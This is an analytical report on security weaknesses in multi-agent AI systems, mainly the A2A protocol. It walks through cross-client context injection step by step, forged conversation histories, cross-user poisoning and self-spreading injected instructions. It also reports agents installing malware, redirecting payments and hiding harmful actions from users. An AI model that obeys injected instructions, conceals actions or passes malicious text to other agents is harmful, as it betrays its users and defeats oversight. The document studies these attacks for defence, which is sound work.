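A remote agent can serve many clients at once, and the A2A specification does not tie a conversation to the client that started it. A client that learns another client's contextId may therefore be able to join that conversation. Lotfi and colleagues described this attack in September 2026 and named it *cross-client context injection*. Unlike Unit 42's attack, it does not require a malicious remote agent, because the attacker is another client.

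Whether the attack works against a particular service depends on how that service stores conversations. Lotfi and colleagues analysed the text of the specification and did not attack any running service.

### How the attack works

Suppose the financial assistant has discussed a customer's portfolio with the research assistant under the identifier ctx-1. The attacker also has an account with the research assistant and has learned that identifier.

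1. The attacker's client logs in under its own name.
2. It sends a message with the contextId ctx-1 and no taskId.
3. The research assistant checks whether the two identifiers match. Without a taskId there is nothing to compare, so the message passes.
4. The research assistant opens a new task in ctx-1, and its model answers with the financial assistant's earlier messages in view.
5. The answer goes to the attacker's client.
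6. The attacker's message stays in the history, and the research assistant's model reads it again when the financial assistant next writes under ctx-1.

In A2A, a remote agent binds each task to the authenticated client that created it, and other clients need authorisation to use it. The attacker avoids this protection by creating a new task instead of using the financial assistant's, so the attacker's client is authorised to read the answer. The leak occurs because the remote agent draws on the old conversation when it answers the new task.

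Lotfi and colleagues list user preferences, earlier approvals and business data among the things a conversation may contain. Stealing them takes a single message and no further action by the victim. Poisoning the conversation takes longer because the victim has to return to it and receive an altered answer. A slanted news briefing alone could mislead the customer. To make the financial assistant buy shares, the attacker would also need the research assistant to pass on an instruction and the financial assistant to obey it.

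### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a login, a valid contextId, and a remote agent that loads a conversation without checking who is asking for it. A login is easy to get if anyone can register for the research assistant, and harder if the service accepts only a few business partners.

An attacker has practically no chance of guessing a conversation's identifier if the software generates it well. In EMQX's *Send Follow-Up Turns Using Task.context_id and Resume Interrupted Tasks*, a guide for developers, the client creates a random identifier in the standard UUIDv4 format, which has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. But Xyne's *a2a specification*, the documentation for another agent framework, gives an example contextId made from a user number and a session number. On a service that used such identifiers, an attacker could find other conversations by trying successive numbers. The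 example doesn't prove that any live service does this, although developers do copy examples.

A leak seems the more likely route. In a sample request from the Agentic AI Foundation, the contextId is part of the web address that a client uses to list its tasks. Servers and proxies often log web addresses, so someone who can read the logs could learn the identifier without access to the conversation. The listing shouldn't reveal other clients' identifiers, because it covers only tasks that the caller is allowed to see.

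Some designs limit what an attacker can do with a leaked conversation identifier. According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker (an agent that passes work to other agents) in MuleSoft's product generates its own contextId for the requests it receives. A contextId that leaks from the conversation between two agents therefore can't be used to enter the conversation between the next two.

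The remaining condition concerns storage, which also varies between software. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a library for building A2A servers, has a storage component that saves and retrieves conversation context as well as tasks. A developer who uses such a component has to make sure it returns a conversation only to clients allowed to read it.

Nobody has published a count of how many services meet all these conditions, or of how often contextIds leak.

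### How Lotfi and colleagues searched the specification

Lotfi and colleagues built A2ABreak, a system that uses language models to turn version 1.0 of the specification into a formal model and then looks for gaps in it. The system extracts definitions and rules in separate passes, merges them, and checks each one against the original text, which produced 929 statements. Only 283 of them describe how an exchange moves from one state to another, for example from waiting for input to working. A2ABreak assembled these into a *finite-state machine*, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it between them. After A2ABreak removed duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions.

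It then searches the map for sequences of allowed steps that violate one of the specification's security goals. The attacker in this search obeys every rule, including the recommendations, and all participants turn on every optional safeguard. This excludes weaknesses that appear only when someone skips a recommended check, so any weakness the search finds is a gap in the rules themselves.

The search produced 17 candidate weaknesses over five runs. Automated verification rejected one and accepted 16. The first three authors then reviewed the 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules prevented the attack.

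The paper summarises these results with two measures. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real. Leaving out the duplicate, it is 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The other measure, *F1*, combines precision with *recall*, the share of all real weaknesses that the search finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The reported F1 of 84.6% follows from a precision of 73.3% only if recall is 100%. That recall can apply only to A2ABreak's own candidates. The automated check rejected one of them, which was indeed wrong, so it discarded no real weaknesses. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the specification has in total, so the real recall is unknown and the F1 adds little to the precision. The precision also depends on the judgement of three of the people who built the system.

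Lotfi and colleagues tested the map-building step on 14 other protocols, comparing the results with state machines that researchers had already drawn up. A2ABreak recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. They used a language model to match labels that had the same meaning but different wording. If A2ABreak's map of A2A has similar gaps, the tool may have missed weaknesses there.

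For comparison, they gave the specification directly to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it for attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, which all failed the same verification, mostly because the model had missed a rule that blocked the attack. This supports building the map first, though the evidence comes from only two runs.

None of these doubts does much to weaken the finding on cross-client context injection. A person can check that finding by reading a few sections of the specification, and the reviewers spent about 15 minutes or less on each one.

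Most of the other ten weaknesses have little to do with prompt injection. For example, a task can wait for input forever because the protocol sets no time limit, and agents that delegate to each other in a circle can all end up waiting. Of the ten, two concern agent discovery, four concern task execution and four concern task interruption. One of the interruption weaknesses is the loss of the user's identity along a chain of agents.

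For context injection, Lotfi and colleagues built a model in Alloy, a tool that searches simplified versions of a system for a case that breaks a stated rule. With A2A's existing protections in place, Alloy found a case in which a client enters a conversation it does not own. After they added an ownership check, Alloy found no such case. This is good evidence that the specification permits the attack and that an ownership check would prevent it. The model cannot show whether developers of real services have already added their own check, and the researchers leave tests on running agents to future work.

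### Who should check ownership?

Lotfi and colleagues want the specification to require remote agents to record which authenticated client created each contextId. If another client uses that contextId, the agent would have to return an authorisation error without accessing the stored conversation. A conversation could still have several participants if its owner authorised them.

Someone had already suggested a similar fix for the official Python software kit. In March 2026 a developer, amit-raut, reported the weakness in version 0.3.25 of the kit and rated its severity 8.6 out of 10. amit-raut wrote that tests had confirmed the weakness, but put the details in a separate disclosure to the project. If the agent's developer switched it on, the proposed code would remember the first caller to use each contextId and reject anyone else.

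The project did not accept that the protocol was at fault. One contributor, mikeas1, replied that A2A does not require a context to belong to a single user, and that each agent's developer decides who may use it. Another, ishymko, added that the kit never uses a contextId to store or fetch anything. It passes the identifier and information about the logged-in user to the developer's own code, so the developer can check access.

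Both sides agree that the protocol has no ownership rule, but they disagree about leaving ownership checks to developers. The contributors reasonably point out that services identify their users in different ways and that some want shared conversations. Lotfi and colleagues do not accept a vague handover to developers as a deliberate design choice. Their position seems stronger for a protocol used between strangers, because the financial assistant's owner has no standard way to find out whether the research assistant checks ownership. ishymko also mentioned fixing "a few bad patterns" in the project's own sample code connecting A2A to Google's Agent Development Kit. A developer who started from that code might not have noticed the problem.

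Sources also disagree about what the specification already requires. Lotfi and colleagues read its mandatory authorisation checks as covering only operations on tasks. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, interprets the same section as requiring a check on every operation. On that reading, the research assistant would have to check the attacker's message too. But the attacker's client is a registered customer, so it would pass a check that confirmed only that. The wider reading helps only if the check also covers the conversation that the message names.

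An ownership rule can still fail. An automated reviewer noted that amit-raut's code kept the list of owners only in working memory, so an attacker could claim someone else's conversation after a restart. The rule also can't distinguish between users who share a login. If the financial assistant uses one account for all its customers, the research assistant treats them all as the same owner.

Lotfi and colleagues reported the finding to the A2A project. They write that its Technical Steering Committee "has responded" and that they are working with the committee on the specification, but they do not describe the response or report any change to the rules.

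Related changes to the official Java kit would not stop the attack either. A change by jmesnil (2026), merged in March, makes the kit reject a message whose contextId does not match its taskId. The attacker sends no taskId, so this check never applies. In June, *feat!: add TaskAuthorizationProvider SPI for per-user task authorization* (kabir, 2026) proposed optional checks on which user may read, create or change a task. These would protect the financial assistant's tasks, but the proposal has no equivalent check for conversations.

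### Why Unit 42 reached a different conclusion

Unit 42 and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, hold that A2A is not to blame for session smuggling. This is consistent with the finding on contexts because the attackers are in different positions. Unit 42's malicious research assistant is one of the two legitimate participants in its conversation, so an ownership check would let all its messages through. In cross-client context injection, the attacker is a second client with no right to the conversation, and a simple comparison of identities would keep it out, however susceptible the models are to injected instructions.

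The two accounts are closer on another of the eleven weaknesses, which is that A2A has no way to verify the skills an agent claims in its Agent Card. A signature on the card proves only who published it. Lotfi and colleagues count this as a gap in the protocol and propose that third parties vouch for skills. That might expose an agent that lies about its skills, but it would not have exposed Unit 42's research assistant, which did supply the news it had promised.

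### When people share a conversation on purpose

An ownership rule cannot help when the attacker is a legitimate participant. People increasingly add one agent to a group chat, where it takes requests from everyone and remembers what they say. In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied *cross-user poisoning*, in which one member of the group gives the agent a rule that it later applies to the others. This involves several people and one agent, so it is not an attack on A2A, but the agent faces the same difficulty as a research assistant whose history contains messages from two clients.

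The tests were built from existing benchmarks for single-user agents, covering airline bookings, office work and Slack. One language model played the human users, each of whom saw only the messages about their own task, while the agent under test saw the whole conversation. The attacker wrote first and then stopped, and the simulated users went on with their requests. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's chosen action while working for someone else.

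The researchers combined 111 tasks with 14 attacks to give 495 pairs, and ran them with and without a filter from the company ProtectAI that looks for injected instructions:

| Model | Attack success rate | With input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

The weakest of the four models was the hardest to attack. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact rates may no longer hold. When five tasks ran in the same session, most of the successful attacks affected at least four of them.

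Patlan and colleagues attribute the results to the labels used in training, which teach a model to tell the system, the user and the assistant apart, but not to tell one user from another. Filtering has a similar problem, because a group assistant should expect instructions from users.

They also compared their attack with ordinary injections in tool results. On the Slack tasks, 82% of the cross-user attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, compared with 1.9% of the ordinary ones. The two attacks used different text as well as different channels, so this gap can't be attributed to the channel alone. The ordinary injections followed a standard template from 2024. The cross-user messages imitated the format of a transcript and contained invented turns in which an administrator issues a new rule and the agent accepts it. They were very different from the "ordinary-looking messages" described in the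 paper's abstract. A fairer test would use the same text in both channels.

The attack also worked on two existing products, which the researchers added to a private Discord server. Continua, an assistant for group chats, put the attacker's link into another user's reminder after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency, redirected a payment to the attacker's account. It keeps one memory across platforms, so a message on Discord changed a payment that someone requested on X. The documented transaction was on Sepolia, a test network, so no real money was involved.

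Patlan and colleagues tested a defence in which a small model sorted users into groups by task, and the agent saw only the history of the relevant group. No attack then succeeded in any of the three settings. The share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell most on Slack, from 81.3% to 66.7%, because a sorting mistake can hide messages that the agent needs. The defence does not stop an attacker who is working on the same task as the victim, since both are in the same group.

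### Forged conversation histories

The invented turns in MURMUR were only text inside a user's message, but some website chatbots have let visitors insert invented turns with the real labels. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Eight of them, which the researchers found on about 8,000 sites, rely on the visitor's browser to keep the record of the conversation and send it back with every new message. These plugins pass the record to the model without checking that it is genuine.

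A visitor can therefore edit the record before sending it. All eight plugins accept forged chatbot replies, and seven also accept forged system messages, which carry the operator's authority. As a result, attacks succeeded three to eight times as often. For example, chatbots took on unauthorised work, such as writing code, in 25–100% of cases, compared with 0–25% when the visitor could write only as a user. None of the affected plugins showed the forged messages in the site owner's dashboard.

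These visitors tamper with their own conversations, so they would pass an ownership check. The plugin has to ensure that the earlier turns are the ones it really exchanged, which it can do by keeping the record on its own server. An A2A remote agent that stores its own history already does this. It still has to control who can add to that history, and a plugin that moved its records to a server would have to do the same.

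The figure of 8,000 sites probably overstates the number of chatbots an attacker could have used. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 sites from their wider sample, only 125 had a working chatbot. The makers of the most widely used plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, fixed the problem after the researchers disclosed it. The second most popular plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged history, but still accepts the history.

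## How does this differ from planting text for a single agent to read?

Unit 42 considers a malicious agent a more advanced danger than a deceptive email or document. Four differences could justify that view:

| | Poisoned document | Malicious remote agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker see the target's replies? | usually not | yes, all of them |
| How many turns does the attacker have? | usually one | as many as the client agent allows |
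| What authority does the source have? | material to read | a partner chosen for the job |
| What does the user see? | usually only the final answer | usually only the final answer |

The first two differences are matters of degree. Greshake and colleagues described injections that make a model fetch further instructions from elsewhere. If the attacker runs the server that supplies them, each request could carry information back, and a planted web page would start a two-way exchange between the attacker and the model.

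### How often planted text works on its own

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for attacks on a single agent. It reports on a public competition run by the company Gray Swan AI with support from several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The main results cover 37 of the 41 scenarios and exclude four from a pilot round.

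In each scenario, an agent was partway through a job for a user. The participant could fill one slot in something the agent was about to read, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could call several tools. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final response.

Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 VL 235B, Meta's SecAlign 70B and two of Amazon's Nova models also fell between these extremes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks,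 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Unit 42's demonstrations also targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was unusually easy to manipulate with ordinary planted text. This weakens the case that the attacks succeeded because of the conversation.

### Why the baseline can't be compared directly with multi-agent results

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested a setup much closer to Unit 42's attack. A user's assistant plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside company's malicious agent. Across seven models, attempts to obtain private data succeeded in 37–88% of cases, and attempts to cause unauthorised actions or change the user's choices in 2–60%.

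The two studies count different things, so their rates of 88% and 8.5% don't show that a malicious agent is ten times as dangerous as a document. The competition's rate is per attempt, and the attempts include every participant's failed drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. At least one succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

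The definition of success differs too. A privacy attack in ConVerse succeeds when the assistant reveals a particular fact to the outside agent. In one example, an estate agent asks about a client's retirement plans, supposedly to find a home that suits an active lifestyle. The assistant should answer some such questions in general terms, so the mistake is giving too much detail. A competitor had to cause a specific harmful action, which is a stricter requirement. About 61% of ConVerse's attacks on actions and choices are upselling, such as steering a buyer towards expensive extras.

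The conditions also helped attackers in some ways and hindered them in others. Competitors saw the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker rarely would. The organisers also asked for the providers' protective filters to be turned off. But competitors could not send a second message after a refusal. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and they did not study attacks that escalate over several turns.

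Even within one type of attack, the success rate depends heavily on the setup. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents act on instructions that should have no authority, such as a planted record in an assistant's memory. The overall success rate was 1.21%, but it varied with the model that wrote the attacks, the service that hosted the target and the wording of the target's system policy. The uncertainty around the estimate was 4.5 times as wide when the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same model.

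### Do extra turns help the attacker?

Unit 42 says attacks over several turns are harder to stop, citing *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model produce content it should refuse. In the study, experienced testers had up to 30 minutes to obtain each of 240 kinds of harmful response from models with added defences. They succeeded in more than 70% of cases against defences for which the reported success rates of automated attacks were in single digits. About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn.

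But Li and colleagues compared people using many turns with software using one. The testers may have done better because they were people, rather than because they had more turns. The researchers suggest limiting testers to one turn in a future experiment. The defended models were also small ones from 2024.

*AutoAdv* (2025) removes this problem by using the same automated attacker throughout. It succeeded in 35% of cases with one turn and 86% with five. That looks like strong evidence for conversation, except that five turns also give the attacker five tries. If each try had an independent 35% chance, the probability of at least one success would be:

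1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 88%

Some requests are harder than others, so real tries at the same request aren't independent. Five separate attempts would therefore probably succeed less often than this, but much of the gain could still come from repetition alone.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) show how much such details matter. They ran five multi-turn jailbreak methods under the same rules. Chain of Attack succeeded against GPT-5 81.1% of the time with up to 50 interactions and its own automated judge. With at most ten interactions, and success counted only when three judges agreed, the rate was 11.3%. The best method under these stricter rules reached 25.2%.

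The study is more informative about adaptation. Two of the methods, Crescendo and X-Teaming, adapt each message to the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Under the strict rules, the two adaptive methods had the highest success rates against all four target models. Against GPT-5, they succeeded in 18.3% and 25.2% of cases, compared with 7.6–11.3% for the planned methods. The methods also differ in other ways, but Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when the researchers replaced only the part that writes the messages.

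This supports Unit 42's view that an attacker gains from seeing the replies. The evidence is indirect, though, because jailbreaks are not attempts by one agent to manipulate another.

A malicious agent also makes long attacks cheaper. *M2S* (2025) notes that multi-turn jailbreaks by people take expert labour and are expensive at scale. A language model can run them against many victims at once. The outside agent in ConVerse already carries out multi-turn attacks. According to *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), it mixes useful replies with attempts to extract data or manipulate the assistant, using progress on the task as an opening. If the assistant resists one attempt, the agent drops it after a few turns.

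### Do models trust other agents more than documents?

Unit 42 says that agents often trust their collaborators by default and refers to a recent study, probably *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025). That study tested whether 18 models would install malware on the computer they ran on when the command came from the user, from hidden text in a retrieved document, or from another agent. The researchers ran each of six versions of the malicious prompt up to three times.

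| Source of the command | Models that obeyed at least once | Share of model and prompt pairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

The middle column gives the study's headline figures. They are high partly because a model counts as "vulnerable" if an attack succeeds once in as many as 18 runs. By that standard, all 13 models in the competition would also be vulnerable to planted text, including the one that resisted 99.5% of attempts. The last column, a count from the detailed results in the study's appendix, better shows the difference between sources.

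The difference is large for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the user with three of the six prompts, the document with none and the other agent with five. This is the best evidence for Unit 42's claim about trust, because Unit 42's financial assistant used the same model. But Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, obeyed the document with all six prompts and the other agent with four.

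Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored every poisoned document here but was the easiest target in the competition, where the attacks were quite different. Lupinacci and colleagues used two fixed messages to deliver an openly suspicious command, whereas competitors could refine their text and aimed for actions that fitted the agent's job.

The bigger problem is the direction of the request. In this experiment, one agent reads the poisoned document and passes the command to a second agent, whose job is to obey the caller because its system message says that other agents invoke it to carry out operations. In Unit 42's demonstrations, the research assistant sent instructions back to the financial assistant that had called it. We therefore learn little from this experiment about whether an agent would obey instructions from an agent it had called.

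*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gives some reason to think this matters. In its experiments, one agent in a pair of unequal status asked the other for something unsafe, and the lower-status agents complied more often. If the same effect applies to delegated work, the financial assistant should be less likely to comply than the second agent in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment. Nobody seems to have tested that directly.

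The second agent also received the command alone, without the suspicious text that might have alerted a model reading the document. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the result to misplaced trust between agents, but they also suggest that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. In the user condition, five models ran the command even though they had recognised it as malicious, which trust in the source can't explain.

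A further test reversed the ranking. The researchers replaced the general-purpose terminal with a tool for checking whether a network address responds, and tried to pass the malicious command along with the address. The attack worked on all three models they tested when the command came from a user or a document, but on none when it came from another agent. In that case, the second agent extracted the address and discarded the rest. With a more flexible tool, the attack through another agent worked on all three models again. An extra agent can therefore sometimes filter out an attack, depending on what its tools can do.

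### Is the attack any less visible to the user?

Ordinary injection can be just as hard for the user to see as session smuggling, although Unit 42 presents invisibility as a key property of the latter. The competition was designed around such hidden attacks, and its participants produced thousands that left no sign in the agent's reply.

The need for concealment made the attacks harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its response met the scenario's conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the action, its response met the conditions only about 24% of the time. A model that follows a planted instruction may still mention it to the user.

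Lupinacci and colleagues likewise report that all 15 models that ran malware from a document also answered the user's question correctly, although the appendix lists some prompts where the answer suffered. A correct answer is therefore little reassurance in either type of attack. The user has a slight advantage with a document because they may be able to open it themselves, but the attacker can hide the text, as Lupinacci and colleagues did with tiny white letters on a white background.

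### Could an MCP server do the same thing?

An MCP server is ordinary software, so an attacker can build one that stores every call it receives and uses a language model to write the results. Unit 42 claims that agent session smuggling exploits A2A "in ways that are not possible in MCP" because MCP servers are generally stateless and have no AI model, but those reasons only describe how developers usually build these servers.

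Suppose the research assistant were an MCP server with a single tool for market news. The financial assistant calls the tool, and the result includes a request to call it again with the customer's industries. The server's model uses those industries to write another question, and so on. The attack would work only if the financial assistant complied, as it did over A2A. The earlier results would stay in the financial assistant's context and link the calls.

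MCP also still had sessions when Unit 42 published its report. The specification in force in 2025 had two ways for a server to make requests during a job. *Sampling* requests text from the client's model, and *elicitation* requests information from the user. A client doesn't have to support either, and can put a person in control of both.

The 2026 revision removed sessions, which makes the protocol stateless and brings it closer to Unit 42's description, but the change does little to limit an attacker. A server can still store as much data from earlier calls as its owner wants and look it up using the identifiers it issues.

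Unit 42's comparison of the two protocols lists several threats they share. One is a tool whose parameters cause the client to include its conversation history in a request. An MCP server could use such a tool to obtain some of the data that the research assistant got by asking questions.

A more modest version of Unit 42's claim holds up. A news tool that kept asking about the customer would be more unusual than an A2A agent that did so, and a developer might notice it. Unit 42 did not try its attack over MCP, so it is unclear whether a model would be more suspicious.

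### Is it just prompt injection by another route?

A sceptic could say that cross-agent injection is ordinary indirect prompt injection. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) puts databases, tools, MCP servers and other outside services into one untrusted category. It calls the agent "honest but vulnerable" because the agent doesn't try to work against its user but may mistake text from these sources for instructions. A remote agent already fits the untrusted category, since its replies enter the client agent's context as tool results.

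Injection through shared memory works by the same mechanism as text planted for a single agent. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the underlying failure *attribution confusion*, meaning that an agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those in untrusted data. If a developer could fix that, both the share purchase in Unit 42's demonstration and an order planted in a news article would fail.

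The practical problem still changes when the source is an agent. Documents rarely contain legitimate requests to the model reading them, so a developer can tell the model to ignore any instructions in them. A remote agent often has a good reason to make a request, and a client agent that ignored every request could not finish many jobs. The client has to judge which requests are reasonable, and an attacker who sees its answers can keep adjusting the next request until it seems reasonable.

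Stealing data also becomes simpler. An attacker who plants a document has to make the agent send the data somewhere, perhaps by email or by opening a web address, and that extra action may look suspicious. A malicious remote agent already has an approved connection and can ask for the data directly. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* treats such leaks as a separate failure because they can happen even when every tool call matches what the user wanted. The customer wanted the financial assistant to contact the research assistant, but had not agreed to share the portfolio with it.

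A company can scan a document before its agent reads it and test the same text against several models. It can't do this with messages that a remote agent hasn't written yet. The remote agent can behave well during a trial and later send different text to each client, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a file.

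## How far does an injected instruction spread, and how long does it last?

Unit 42's research assistant manipulated one victim, a financial assistant, in one session. In ordinary use, the financial assistant might also brief other agents, save notes about the customer and work from those notes the next day. A planted instruction could spread through the briefings or the notes. How far it spreads depends on whether agents have to pass it on or can all read it in the same place, and how long it lasts depends on what their software saves.

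### Chains and shared conversations

In a *chain*, each agent reads only what the previous one sends, so an instruction reaches the end only if every agent along the way passes it on. Suppose each agent does so 80% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the instruction survives three steps is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Over ten steps it falls to about 11%.

In a *shared conversation*, every agent reads the instruction directly and none has to repeat it. Suppose ten agents read it, and each obeys only 20% of the time. The probability that at least one obeys is:

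1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The 80% and 20% figures are illustrative. Unlike a chain, a shared conversation is safe only if every agent that reads it resists the injected instruction.

On average, two of the ten readers would obey, and the damage depends on what those two can do. An agent that trades shares can do far more harm than one that corrects spelling. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a test in which an infected agent with few capabilities passed malicious text to a more capable one through a shared messaging channel, so the attacker did not have to compromise the second agent directly.

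Independence is a questionable assumption because agents built on the same model tend to be vulnerable to the same text. In the extreme case, a given text works on every agent or on none. An attack would then succeed 80% of the time in the three-step chain and only 20% of the time in the shared conversation. Real systems are probably in between, so assuming independence is likely to understate the risk in chains and overstate it in shared conversations.

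### Tests on small teams

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying text with a simpler version that told the first agent to give the second an instruction but didn't order the text to be repeated. When agents saw only partial histories, the simpler version rarely got beyond the second agent, so longer chains needed self-copying. When all agents shared the full history, self-copying helped much less with GPT-4o, raising the success rate by about 14%. For data theft in larger teams, the simpler version did slightly better, probably because the agents already had a complicated job to coordinate and copying the text made it harder.

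GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 did, but copied it more accurately when it complied. Overall, GPT-4o was easier to infect. That ranking matters little now, but the same problem could recur with any model that follows instructions more precisely than its predecessor.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements of agents using newer models. Six coding agents worked on a shared project, and the researchers instructed one to spread an ideology, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI. In one arrangement, this agent could message all the others. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. The ideology spread much less in the second arrangement because the intermediary usually failed to pass it on. However, the researchers had used automated search to tune the first agent's instructions in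 the first arrangement, which may account for part of the drop.

Whether agents adopted a cause also depended on its content. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted the cause of AI supremacy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not, though Haiku readily adopted the cause of whales. A brief warning in the agents' system messages prevented nearly all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

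The evidence from A2A itself is weaker. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, October 2026) reports results mostly from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The first experiment was a group chat of three agents, one of which held a secret. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed, and the one time the agent revealed it, the other two did not repeat it.

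Further tests tried to make the agents break simple rules, such as a ban on a certain word. The attacks succeeded in 0% to 40% of runs, with only three to five runs per test. According to the paper's discussion section, once one agent broke a rule, others "often followed", but the results don't show how often. All the agents had received the malicious prompt, so they may have obeyed it separately. The researchers also noticed that a prompt that worked well on one agent tended to work on others, which is another reason to doubt that the agents' failures were statistically independent.

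For the A2A test, Qiao and colleagues adapted one of Google's examples so that a coordinating agent passed requests to agents below it. A single request for a secret key failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. A constant chance of about 6% per message would produce a similar result, so this doesn't show that the agents became more compliant as the conversation went on. In another test, an agent opened a sensitive file in two of five trials, and in all five when the request included a claim that the file was safe. A coordinator between the attacker and the target therefore doesn't guarantee protection, but five trials are too few to establish a reliable rate. The malicious requests came from the user, so these tests did not involve a hostile remote agent.

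### Longer chains

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured longer chains on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run continuously and take part in group chats. An infected assistant persuades another to add malicious text to the file of instructions it loads at startup. The newly infected assistant then does the same to others it meets. Depending on the version of the attack, each assistant writes out the text for the next, shares a web link, or recommends a *skill*, an installable package of instructions and code.

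In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each assistant works for one person and has a private memory. The assistants have no contact with each other, but the people exchange files. An assistant reads a poisoned report, saves the malicious instruction in its memory, and includes it in a later document that another assistant reads. The main version of the attack also relies on a web service that the attacker runs. Infected assistants send each new file to this service, which returns it with a fresh copy of the malicious text.

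Both studies measured how often an infection that had got so far went one step further:

| Source | What carries the text | Model | Chance of each further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | text that each agent writes out | MiniMax-M2.5 | 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | web link | MiniMax-M2.5 | 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues | skill | MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | shared file and attacker's service | GPT-5.6 Luna | 71% |
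| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | shared file and attacker's service | Kimi K2.6 | 84% |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | shared file and attacker's service | GPT-OSS-120B | 93% |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | shared file and attacker's service | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% |

Small differences in these rates compound over a long chain. If the steps were independent, an instruction with a 74% chance of surviving each step would survive five steps 22% of the time, while one with a 96% chance would do so 82% of the time.

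The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. MiniMax-M2.5, the default model in the first study, was the most compliant of the five models Zhang and colleagues tested. The complete attack on a single new victim succeeded in 84% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5, but in 40% with Kimi-K2.5. The rates from *Share-Borne AI Virus* also depend on whether anyone reads an infected file, and they include a correction for simulations that ended while an infection was still spreading.

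The results for GPT-5.6 Luna are the most relevant to current commercial models. The poisoned file infected at least one assistant in 80% of runs, and the infection reached a fourth assistant in sequence in 24%. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the infection reached 60–80% of the assistants. But finding text that worked on Luna took 4,002 development runs. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of infections were reaching a second assistant. They expect such attacks to be more expensive against stronger models, but still possible.

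Infection spread fairly slowly in the larger simulations, by about one assistant every two time steps. In the main tests, an assistant that read an infected file usually adopted the instruction, in 69% of cases for Luna and every time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But clean assistants mostly read clean files. Just over half of the infected assistants in the larger simulations infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One widely read file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Such a file works much like a shared conversation, because the instruction can reach each reader directly instead of passing through a chain of agents.

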